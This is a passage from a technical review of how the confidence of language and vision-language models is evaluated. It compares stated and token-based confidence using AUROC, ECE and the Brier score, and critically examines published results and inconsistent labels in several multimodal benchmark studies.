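A precision–recall curve uses the same thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that the user accepts. The area under the curve is the sum of each increase in recall multiplied by the precision at that point, which comes to 0.78 for the ten answers. This is only about 0.18 higher than a random ranking would get, since a random ranking's area is about equal to the model's accuracy of 0.60.

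Dang and colleagues therefore also report an area normalized by this base rate. They define it in words, and their figures fit the formula

$$\text{normalized area} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}.$$

A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The ten answers score (0.78 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.44. A ranking can have a high precision–recall area and still be no better than chance. On MMBench, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a precision–recall area of 0.875, but the model got about 87.8% of the questions right, so the normalized area was −0.02.

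The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on whether correct or wrong answers are the target, while AUROC is the same either way. To find mistakes, a researcher can rank the answers from lowest to highest confidence and measure precision and recall for the wrong ones. For the ten answers, this gives an area of 0.79 against a base rate of 0.40, or 0.65 after normalization.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

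AUROC does not depend directly on accuracy, since it compares right answers with wrong ones however many there are of each. It does depend on which questions are in the test. The model from the section on the Brier score gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right, and states those rates as its confidence. If the test has 100 questions of each kind, AUROC is 0.5 within each set, because the model states the same confidence for every question in it.

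Combining the sets gives 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, or 6,400 pairs. In 3,325 pairs, a right answer to an easy question beats a wrong answer to a hard one. Another 2,750 pairs are ties. AUROC for the combined test is

$$\frac{3325 + 0.5 \times 2750}{6400} = 0.73.$$

The whole gain comes from the model giving lower confidence on the harder kind of question. This is useful to someone who wants to send hard questions to a human, but among the hard questions alone, the model's confidence would not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

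Pooling can also lower AUROC if a model ranks its answers well within each set but is more confident on the harder one. Byun and colleagues report both pooled and separate scores, and the two are mostly close. For example, the stated confidence of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.75, 0.69 and 0.74 on the open questions in the three datasets, and 0.71 when those questions were pooled.

An alternative is to compute AUROC for each task and average the results. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) does this for 17 sets of text-only questions. Averaging by task prevents differences between tasks from raising the score, although each task still mixes easier and harder questions. It also gives small tasks as much weight as large ones. The average for mathematics includes a competition set of 60 problems, on which AUROC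 had a standard deviation of 0.08 across resampled sets of replies, compared with 0.01 on a set of 1,351 problems.

### Ranking against calibration

Del and colleagues evaluate confidence by AUROC alone. They argue that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, which ECE and the Brier score penalize even when the ranking is good. If a model gives 99% confidence to answers that are probably right and 95% to answers that are probably wrong, its scores are still informative, and Platt scaling can convert them into sensible probabilities.

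Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, prioritize calibration over AUROC because AUROC does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy. In one of their comparisons, averaged over nine text-only models on mathematics problems, the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, ranked answers well (AUROC 0.79) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.50). This probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so it is close to zero for almost any answer and cannot be read as the chance that the answer is right. It ranked answers well largely because wrong answers tended to come with longer responses, which have smaller products.

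The ECE figures in that study need care because the researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which changes ECE but leaves AUROC about the same. A model that always states 90% confidence and is normally right 90% of the time would have an ECE of 0.40 on such a sample, where only half the answers are right. Still, for the researchers' own confidence score, ECE and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across models (−0.15), so neither can substitute for the other.

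The choice between measuring ranking and measuring calibration depends on who uses the confidence score. A patient or doctor who reads "90%" takes it to mean a 90% chance of being correct, and has no graded answers to correct it with. Byun and colleagues give the example of a clinician who skips a laboratory test because a model is 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis. Deciding which answers to check also requires calibrated probabilities. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. With calibrated confidence, that means checking every answer below 95%, whereas a ranking alone shows which answers to check first but not where to stop.

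A developer with graded answers can easily repair poor calibration by rescaling the confidence scores. In the medical study, 100 to 200 graded examples were enough to fit even the version with the hallucination score. Rescaling can't repair poor ranking, so a low AUROC is the more serious defect for this developer.

That argument holds only while new questions resemble the graded ones. The small model described earlier stated about 87% confidence on photographs of food, however dark they were. It was nearly always right on the clean photographs, so a correction fitted on them would have raised 87% to nearly 100% and made the overconfidence on dark ones worse. In the medical study, the combined correction transferred fairly well from one dataset to another, but all three datasets contain medical images with similar kinds of questions.

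## Stated confidence and token probabilities: why they are assessed differently

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token confidence is better. Tian and colleagues found stated numbers better calibrated for chat models, while other text-only studies favor token probabilities. The findings differ partly because "token confidence" refers to several formulas. The choice of formula affects ECE, the Brier score and AUROC differently, and none of the formulas directly measures the chance that an answer is right.

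### Three token scores

For a multiple-choice question, the usual score compares the option letters. If $z_k$ is the log-probability of letter $k$ at the point where the model writes its answer, the score is a softmax over the letters:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the mug question offers four options, and the model gives 0.56 to the letter for "4", 0.14 to the other three letters together and 0.30 to other tokens, such as "The". The softmax removes those other tokens and gives 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80, instead of the raw score of 0.56. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes both scores, which can rank answers differently. For example, an answer whose letter gets 0.60, with the other letters getting the remaining 0.40, ranks above the mug answer on the raw score but below it after normalization.

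An open answer has no fixed list of alternatives. One score is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities given earlier. It shrinks as answers get longer. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.95 scores only 0.36. Kim and Kang therefore use a length-normalized score, the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\right)$$

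For the 20-token answer, this gives 0.95. Ferdous instead uses the ordinary average, which is less sensitive to a single low-probability token. If three tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, their product is 0.10, their geometric mean is 0.46 and their ordinary average is 0.69. The low-probability token might be the only one that matters, such as the number in "mug number 4".

### Scores that mix the two approaches

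P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, reads a token probability but asks whether a proposed answer is right. Wang and colleagues write the score as

$$P(\text{"True"} \mid x, \hat{y}, \text{judgment prompt}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $\hat{y}$ is the model's whole response, including any reasoning. A researcher can also divide by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If these get 0.60 and 0.20, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

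A second hybrid starts from the stated number. When a model writes "95", it also gave some probability to other digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses those probabilities to compute the expected value of each digit, which gives an expected number of

$$10\sum_d d\,P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_d d\,P(\text{units} = d).$$

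Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit after the 9 is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The expected number is 88 + 3.5 = 91.5. This treats the two digits as independent. If the model would split the units digit evenly between 5 and 0 after an 8, the exact answer would be 91.3, so the error here is only 0.2. The formula needs a separate rule for 100, whose first digit would otherwise count as a 1 in the tens place.

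Some models have a single token for each number from 0 to 100. For these models, the expected number is exactly $\sum_i q_i\, i$, where the $q_i$ are the token probabilities that Li and colleagues train in ConfTuner.

| Score | What the probability concerns | Values | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Whether the answer is right | Mostly round numbers | The reply's text |
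| Softmax over letters | Which letter comes next | Continuous | Probabilities of all the letters |
| Whole-answer probability | This exact wording | Continuous | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| Length-normalized probability | A typical token of this wording | Continuous | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| P(True) | Whether "True" comes next | Continuous | A second query and the probability of "True" |
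| Expected stated number | The numbers the model might have written | Continuous | Probabilities of the digits |

### One claim in several wordings

Suppose the model answers the mug question "4" with probability 0.45, "four" with 0.35, "four mugs" with 0.10 and "3" with 0.10. The first three replies all claim that four mugs have no steam, so that claim has a probability of 0.90, but the token score of the reply "4" is only 0.45. If 90% of such answers are right, the token score gives an ECE of 0.45, even though the probabilities of the claims are perfectly calibrated. It gives a Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.09 for a stated confidence of 90%.

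Splitting an answer's probability across its possible wordings can lower AUROC when some answers have more wordings than others. A name may have many acceptable forms, while "yes" has few, so in a test that mixes the two kinds of question, correct names could rank below wrong yes-or-no answers because their probability is divided among more wordings. If every question split its probability in the same way, AUROC would not change, because halving every score preserves the order. Length normalization reduces the effect of length but does not add together the probabilities of different wordings.

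Option letters avoid this problem because each claim has only one letter. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 model variants with 1 to 32 billion parameters on text-only questions. On multiple-choice questions, the softmax over letters was the best calibrated of their confidence measures, and stated numbers were the worst. When they removed the options and used the average token probability of the answer, ECE was 0.54, worse than the 0.49 from converting the models' verbal hedges into numbers.

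### Round numbers, fine differences and access

A model that states 95% confidence in each of two answers may have token scores of 0.97 and 0.91 for them. AUROC treats the stated values as a tie, but the token scores rank one answer above the other. This finer ranking helps only if it tends to put correct answers above incorrect ones. The ten invented answers have four tied pairs and an AUROC of 0.79. Breaking those ties without reordering any other pair could give an AUROC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.88.

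Rounding a calibrated probability to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 0.025, which raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.001. The score worsens more when a model uses so few values that answers with very different chances of being right get the same one. For ECE, stated confidence can have one bin per value, but token probabilities are continuous, so comparing the two requires the same wider bins for both.

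Anyone who can read a reply can record its stated confidence, but comparing it with token probabilities is not always possible, because some companies' interfaces do not return them and others return only those of the most likely few tokens. Researchers sometimes replace the missing probability with the share of repeated answers that agree. With ten samples, that share can take only 11 values, so ties occur, as they do with stated confidence. The share is also noisy. If an answer has a true probability of 0.80, the estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.13, which adds 0.016 to the expected Brier score of an otherwise calibrated confidence score.

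### Answers that follow a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. If the trace ends with "so four mugs have no steam", the model only has to copy its conclusion, and it may give the token "4" a probability of 0.99. That probability reflects how reliably the model copies and leaves out the chance that the reasoning was wrong.

In symbols, the probability of an answer $a$ before any reasoning is an average over all the traces $r$ that the model might write:

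$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 60% of the model's reasoning traces conclude that the answer is 4 and 40% that it is 3, and the model then repeats the trace's conclusion as its answer with probability 0.99. It answers "4" about 60% of the time, but the token score is 0.99 whichever answer it gives. If 4 is right, ECE and the Brier score are both about 0.39. If the model stated 60% confidence every time, ECE would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.24.

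AUROC can still be informative, because a token score of 0.9999 ranks above one of 0.998. Researchers should keep the log-probabilities, since rounding both scores to 1 would create a tie.

Measurements from reasoning models fit this account, though they do not directly show that answer tokens are nearly certain. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a measure based on log-probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the final answer than in the reasoning. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early, finds that token confidence spikes where the final answer first appears in the reasoning trace. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the formal one.

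A confidence score computed over a whole reasoning trace can depend on the trace's length. DeepConf, a method for choosing among reasoning traces, averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. A longer trace has more windows, so a low average is more likely. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 traces from a small model on two mathematics tests and found that the DeepConf score was largely a measure of length. Because length predicts whether an answer is right, the score can have a good AUROC without measuring doubt about any particular step.

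*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* notes that neither of its two first-token scores measures the probability of a final answer that comes after reasoning. Averaging over many sampled reasoning traces does estimate this probability, $P(a \mid x)$, but requires generating a full reply for each trace.

### When each measure is fair

ECE and the Brier score treat a number as the probability that an answer is correct. This is reasonable for stated confidence, because the prompt asks for that probability. It is also reasonable for P(True), and for a softmax over answer letters when the model answers without reasoning first. For the token probability of an open-ended answer, a high ECE may mean only that the answer can be worded in several ways.

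If a token score is shown to users as a percentage, its raw ECE and Brier score still matter, because users will read the percentage as the chance that the answer is correct. To learn how much information the score contains, researchers should first recalibrate both the token scores and the stated confidence on one set of graded answers, then compare their Brier scores on another set.

AUROC is better for comparing raw scores because it needs no recalibration. It does not remove the effects of wording, length or question type, and it gives stated confidence only half credit when a correct and an incorrect answer tie. Users face these ties too, since two answers marked 95% look equally reliable. For any of the three measures, the comparison is fair only if both scores refer to the same answer and use the same correctness label.

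### Seven multimodal models on six benchmarks

Dang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, using five open models and two from OpenAI. The token score was the softmax over the option letters, and for stated confidence the model gave a number from 0 to 100 for every option. The results here are averages over MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, three of the six benchmarks.

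| Model | ECE: token | ECE: stated | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

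Token confidence had the higher AUROC for every model on each of these benchmarks. It was also better calibrated, with a lower ECE, in 13 of 15 comparisons for the open models, but stated confidence had the lower ECE in all six for the OpenAI models. Training may explain part of this. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, generally made token probabilities better at ranking answers but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of stated confidence.

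On MMMU-Pro, the hardest of the six benchmarks, however, stated confidence ranked answers better than token confidence for MiniCPM-V-2.6, both InternVL models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For InternVL2.5-4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.32 for token confidence.

Some of the most striking figures are weak evidence. On ScienceQA, InternVL2.5-4B had an ECE of 0.009 for token confidence and 0.076 for stated confidence. Its accuracy of 99.35% corresponds to one error in 154 questions, so stating 100% every time would have given an ECE of 0.006, lower than either. Its stated confidence did worse mainly because it was too low for such an easy test. The AUROC also depends on that single error.

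Other results have inconsistent labels. Dang and colleagues report each precision–recall area both raw and normalized by accuracy, so a reader can reverse the formula for normalization to find the accuracy behind it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{normalized area}}{1 - \text{normalized area}}$$

GPT-4o's token confidence had an ECE of 0.549 on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, but this should not count as a calibration finding. The areas of 0.237 and 0.037 imply an accuracy of 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options, while Dang and colleagues' accuracy table lists 68.1%. The five open models had token ECEs of only 0.04 to 0.12 on the same benchmark. Dang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's high ECE to difficult reasoning, but a mismatch between the options and the labels would explain it better than poor calibration.

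GPT-4o-mini's result on MMStar has a milder version of this problem. Its ECE was 0.437 for token confidence and 0.191 for stated confidence. The listed accuracy is 57.7%, but the areas for both scores imply 43.7%. If 57.7% of the answers were right, overconfidence could contribute at most 0.423 to the ECE, so the lower accuracy fits the token ECE of 0.437 better. Both scores seem to use the same labels, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its exact size.

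Token confidence and stated confidence differed most in ranking for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConBench, with AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.359 respectively. The areas under the curves imply that 77.7% of the model's answers were right, but the accuracy table lists 49.7%. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.387, which overconfidence alone could produce at 49.7% accuracy but not at 77.7%. The ranking and calibration figures may therefore come from different sets of labels.

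The way Dang and colleagues define the stated score could also lower its AUROC. They grade the option with the highest token probability and use the number the model stated for that option. If the model chose a different option in words, this number describes an answer it did not give. This happens in one of their examples, where the model chose South Carolina with 99% stated confidence, but the highest token confidence was 90% for Georgia, the correct answer. The example also lists a token confidence of 80% for South Carolina. Softmax probabilities must add up to 100%, so these numbers cannot come from the formula in the paper.

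### Combining the two signals

Dang and colleagues combine the scores in a logistic model with five inputs: the log-odds of the token score, the log-odds of the stated score, the log-odds of an agreement score, the gap between the two most probable options, and the negative entropy of the option probabilities. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many options. With $p$ for token confidence and $s$ for stated confidence, the agreement score is

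$$\exp\left(-\frac{|p-s|^2}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly disagreement lowers it. They fit the weights on graded answers and require every weight to be zero or positive. A final shift of the log-odds, described earlier, makes mean confidence match accuracy.

The combined score usually had a lower ECE than either raw score. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, its ECE was 0.024, compared with 0.419 for stated confidence and 0.514 for token confidence. The comparison favors the combined score because only that score was fitted to graded answers. Platt scaling the token score alone could have removed much of the same error. On ScienceQA, where some raw scores were already well calibrated, combining the scores made ECE slightly worse for three models.

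Fitting a scale does not give the combined score the same advantage in AUROC, where results were mixed. For the open models on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, the combined score beat the better single score in eight comparisons and lost in seven, mostly by small amounts. On MMMU-Pro, the combined score's AUROC for MiniCPM-V-2.6 was 0.46, compared with 0.58 for stated confidence alone.

The design explains some of these losses. MiniCPM-V-2.6's token score had an AUROC of 0.44 on MMMU-Pro, so higher scores went with more errors, but the logistic model can't give the score a negative weight. Agreement also doesn't always indicate correctness. If both scores are 0.30, they agree perfectly, so the agreement score raises the estimate even though both signals rate the answer as doubtful.

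### The same answers after different prompts

A token probability depends on all the text before the token. Kim and Kang measured how much this matters with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of text-only questions, which makes 20 combinations. Each model answered and stated a probability in a single reply. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and computed the length-normalized score of the same answer in three contexts:

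- **Bare question.** The prompt contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer.
- **Answer slot.** The prompt contains only the question, and "Answer:" begins the model's reply.
- **Original prompt.** The prompt asks for a short guess and a probability, and "Guess:" begins the reply. This is where the model produced the answer.

| Average over 20 combinations | Stated | Token: bare question | Token: answer slot | Token: original prompt |
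|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.757 |
| Area under risk–coverage curve | 0.444 | 0.496 | 0.511 | 0.392 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token confidence when token confidence was measured after the bare question, but worse when it was measured after the original prompt. Switching to the original prompt raised the AUROC of token confidence in all 20 combinations. Because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not their scale, the switch must have altered how token confidence ranked the answers.

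The average ECE of the token score hardly moved, although the score went from usually below accuracy to always above it. Its mean was 0.149 after the bare question, below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 0.732 after the original prompt, above accuracy in all 20. Within each combination, the difference between stated and token ECE changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of the difference (0.304). Which score was better calibrated changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in all eight the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in both contexts. Under AUROC, the better score changed in 13 combinations, and the intervals excluded zero in both contexts in eight of them.

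Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. When the reply began with "Answer:", adding this instruction to the question raised token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability made little difference to the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably helped because a model given only a question tends to start with a full sentence, so the style of a short answer lowers its probability.

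Terranova and colleagues found a similar dependence on the prompt for multiple-choice questions. The ECE of letter probabilities was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the models also had to express their confidence in words, following examples.

Kim and Kang's models always wrote the most probable next token, so an answer also tends to score higher in the context that produced it. The researchers collected a second set of answers with a prompt that did not ask for confidence. In the original context, these answers scored 0.187 lower than the original ones, but after the bare question, the two sets differed by only 0.008.

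Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer creates a different error. In the original context, it lowered the mean token score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The higher AUROC is misleading because the score now uses the answer key. When the model is right, the reference often matches the model's own answer and gets a high probability.

Recalibration doesn't remove the dependence on context. After isotonic regression within each context, the Brier score was 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt. Applying the correction from the original prompt to scores from the bare question added 0.124 to the Brier score, and the reverse added 0.149. A developer therefore has to recalibrate a token score after changing the prompt.

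The effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, which have no instruction tuning, and in multiple-choice questions. When the models chose a letter, the average change in the ECE difference was only 0.071, and Qwen3.5-9B accounted for most of it. Dang and colleagues also used option letters, so their comparison may be less sensitive to the prompt than one with open answers. Kim and Kang did not test answers that follow written reasoning, or any images.

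They turn their results into a checklist for studies that compare the two kinds of confidence.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | Confirmation that the token score and the label refer to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | The full prompt and chat template before the scored answer, and where the answer starts |
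| Token aggregation | How the study combines token probabilities |
| Correctness rule | The grading rule and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE |
| Estimator | The ECE estimator and its bins |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the difference, with no winner named unless they exclude zero |
| Supplied answer | The source and exact wording of any answer the model did not write itself |

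Papers often omit some of these details. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 published studies, which reported both the prompt and the answer's position in it for 11 of the methods. For questions about images, the context also includes the image, so a study should report the image's resolution and position in the prompt.

### Evidence from inside language models

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) predicted the stated confidence of the language model Gemma from its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. Activations at a position next to the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what any combination of answer-token probabilities could explain. This is direct evidence that stated confidence is more than a rounded version of token confidence. The extra information could reflect habits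 unrelated to correctness, such as giving certain numbers more often.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a different internal signal, one that tracks accuracy. They had three text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the share of right answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted stated confidence.

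The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, so the two directions had no special alignment. Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each signal and again found angles close to those between random sets.

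Their comparison separates stated confidence from an accuracy signal that researchers must train a probe to find, but it does not show that stated confidence and token probability are independent. The relationship also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed directions from the difference between high and low groups, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They attribute the reversal to reasoning. But their combined prompt has the model state its confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so the instruction to solve the problem may be responsible.

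Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and adjusted the activations so that the model would state a number near that target. On mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell as follows.

| Model | Token probability | Stated | Stated, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
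| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The high ECE of the token probabilities would make sense if the models gave their final answers probabilities near 1 after working through each problem. The improvement in the last column required graded answers to train the probe, and the adjusted confidence is an average over 50 replies. Because the model states its confidence without reference to a particular answer, the adjusted figure describes its chance of solving the question, and a user who wants to know whether one specific solution is right needs a different number.

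*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much information a model's stated confidence can omit. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. On the same questions, the entropy of its first answer token had an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe of its activations had an AUROC of 0.81.

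Cacioli then trained the model to state how often it had been right in ten attempts at each training question. His preregistered version failed because it kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the training targets were high. After he included the other questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.77, above that of token entropy. Nearly every stated confidence was then either 5% or 95%, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

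## How well multimodal models' stated confidence has scored

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran one of the first tests of stated confidence on images. They chose 39 difficult private photographs taken in Japan and asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision to count the objects or people in them, or to name the place.

GPT-4V and Gemini were about equally accurate, at 51.2% and 50.0%, but GPT-4V's average stated confidence was 62.6% and Gemini's was 88.4%. Their ECEs were 11.3% and 38.4%, and nearly all of that difference comes from the models' stated confidence rather than their accuracy. For both models, net calibration error was exactly the negative of ECE, so neither was underconfident in any bin.

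Gemini's accuracy of exactly 50.0% isn't possible with 39 answers graded right or wrong, so it must have had a different number of graded answers. GPT-4V's average also includes replies such as the 0% it gave when it declined to count a flock of birds. Both models gave wrong answers with 100% confidence when shown five octopuses. GPT-4V counted one and Gemini counted two.

For six counting photographs, the researchers also asked the models for a range that should contain the true number 95% of the time. For a photograph of 23 lamps, GPT-4V gave a range of 12 to 22 and Gemini gave 15 to 19, so neither range included the true number.

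### Ten models on image questions

Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in May 2025, sorting ten models into three groups. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini can use images as part of their reasoning. Skywork-R1V2, Kimi-VL-Thinking and OpenAI's o1 reason at length, but only in text. The other five are ordinary instruction-tuned models. All ten models reasoned step by step before giving an answer and a percentage, and the researchers computed ECE with ten bins.

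Four of the five benchmarks use still images. MMMU-Pro (here with ten options per question) covers many university subjects, Visual SimpleQA has short factual questions, and MathVista and MathVision test mathematics with diagrams. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | Reasoning | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | With images | 73.7%; 0.047 | 73.6%; 0.085 | 50.0%; 0.242 | 56.0%; 0.111 |
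| o4-mini | With images | 68.7%; 0.174 | 66.5%; 0.069 | 48.5%; 0.388 | 52.4%; 0.327 |
| o1 | In text | 70.4%; 0.245 | 70.6%; 0.145 | 46.7%; 0.474 | 51.0%; 0.447 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | In text | 55.2%; 0.312 | 45.5%; 0.365 | 44.7%; 0.438 | 39.6%; 0.427 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | In text | 45.2%; 0.433 | 39.3%; 0.476 | 46.7%; 0.475 | 30.5%; 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0%; 0.321 | 67.1%; 0.275 | 47.9%; 0.485 | 43.0%; 0.535 |
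| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Instruction-tuned | 38.7%; 0.496 | 32.2%; 0.252 | 45.5%; 0.418 | 24.9%; 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8%; 0.392 | 49.6%; 0.371 | 49.9%; 0.466 | 40.8%; 0.580 |
| InternVL3 78B | Instruction-tuned | 55.1%; 0.387 | 44.0%; 0.402 | 47.1%; 0.480 | 34.2%; 0.617 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7%; 0.492 | 35.3%; 0.421 | 42.6%; 0.482 | 28.3%; 0.612 |

On every benchmark, o3 and o4-mini had lower ECEs than all the other models. Most of the others were above 0.25 on nearly all the benchmarks, and on MathVision every instruction-tuned model was above 0.5.

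A higher ECE in this table doesn't always mean that a model stated higher confidence. A model's mean confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE, which on MMMU-Pro is 0.88 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 0.97 for GPT-4.1. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equals these limits. Qwen2.5-VL 7B would then have stated lower confidence on average than GPT-4.1 but had a higher ECE because it got far fewer questions right.

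The MathVista accuracy figures look wrong. They range only from 42.6% to 50.0%, while the same ten models are spread over 31 percentage points on MathVision and 35 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen2.5-VL 72B almost ties with o3 on MathVista but is 15 points behind on MathVision. A grading program that failed on one type of answer could cause this by capping every model's score at about the same level.

A grader that rejects right answers would also inflate ECE. On MathVista, o3's mean confidence was at most 0.74. If o3 had answered 75% of the questions correctly and the grader had rejected a third of those answers, its measured accuracy would be 50%, and most or all of its apparent overconfidence could come from the grader. This is only one possible explanation, but the MathVista figures are weak evidence about calibration until someone regrades the answers.

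### The same content as image and as text

Xuan and colleagues tested models on a version of MMMU-Pro that prints the whole question inside the image. Accuracy and calibration were both worse than when the question came as text, even for o3 and o4-mini. All the instruction-tuned models had ECEs above 0.4, whereas GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and InternVL3 had been below 0.4 with text questions.

IsoBench separates reading an image from solving the problem more directly, because each problem comes both as an image and as text. For example, a function can appear as a plot or an equation. The overall columns in this table combine mathematics, games, science and algorithms.

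| Model | Overall ECE: image | Overall ECE: text | Mathematics ECE: image | Mathematics ECE: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 0.364 | 0.120 | 0.304 | 0.008 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 0.462 | 0.284 | 0.376 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.111 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.467 | 0.284 | 0.377 | 0.069 |
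| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 | 0.353 | 0.008 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.412 | 0.198 | 0.339 | 0.007 |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | 0.411 | 0.372 | 0.327 | 0.257 |

Nine of the ten models had a higher overall ECE with images. Xuan and colleagues explain that the text versions of the mathematics problems were relatively easy, and that models did worse on the images but often stated high confidence anyway.

For example, Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 60.3% of the mathematics problems right from images, with an ECE of 0.353, so its mean confidence was probably about 96%. If it was equally confident when the problems were given as text, where its ECE was 0.008, it got about 95% right. On this estimate, its error rate rose from about 5% to 40% when the equation was shown as an image, but its stated confidence did not fall.

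The exception is o3, but its low overall ECE of 0.037 with images is misleading. Its image ECE was 0.088 for mathematics, 0.162 for games, 0.094 for science and 0.034 for algorithms. The overall figure is lower than three of these because overconfidence in some categories cancelled underconfidence in others. A plain average of the four categories is about 0.095 for both images and text, which suggests that o3 was about equally well calibrated on both.

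### Video

The fifth benchmark, VideoMMMU, uses educational videos. Its questions test perception of what the video shows, comprehension of the material, and adaptation (applying the material to a new problem). The models received 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.6%; 0.073 | 71.2%; 0.051 | 41.7%; 0.092 |
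| o4-mini | 72.8%; 0.125 | 67.5%; 0.172 | 39.2%; 0.293 |
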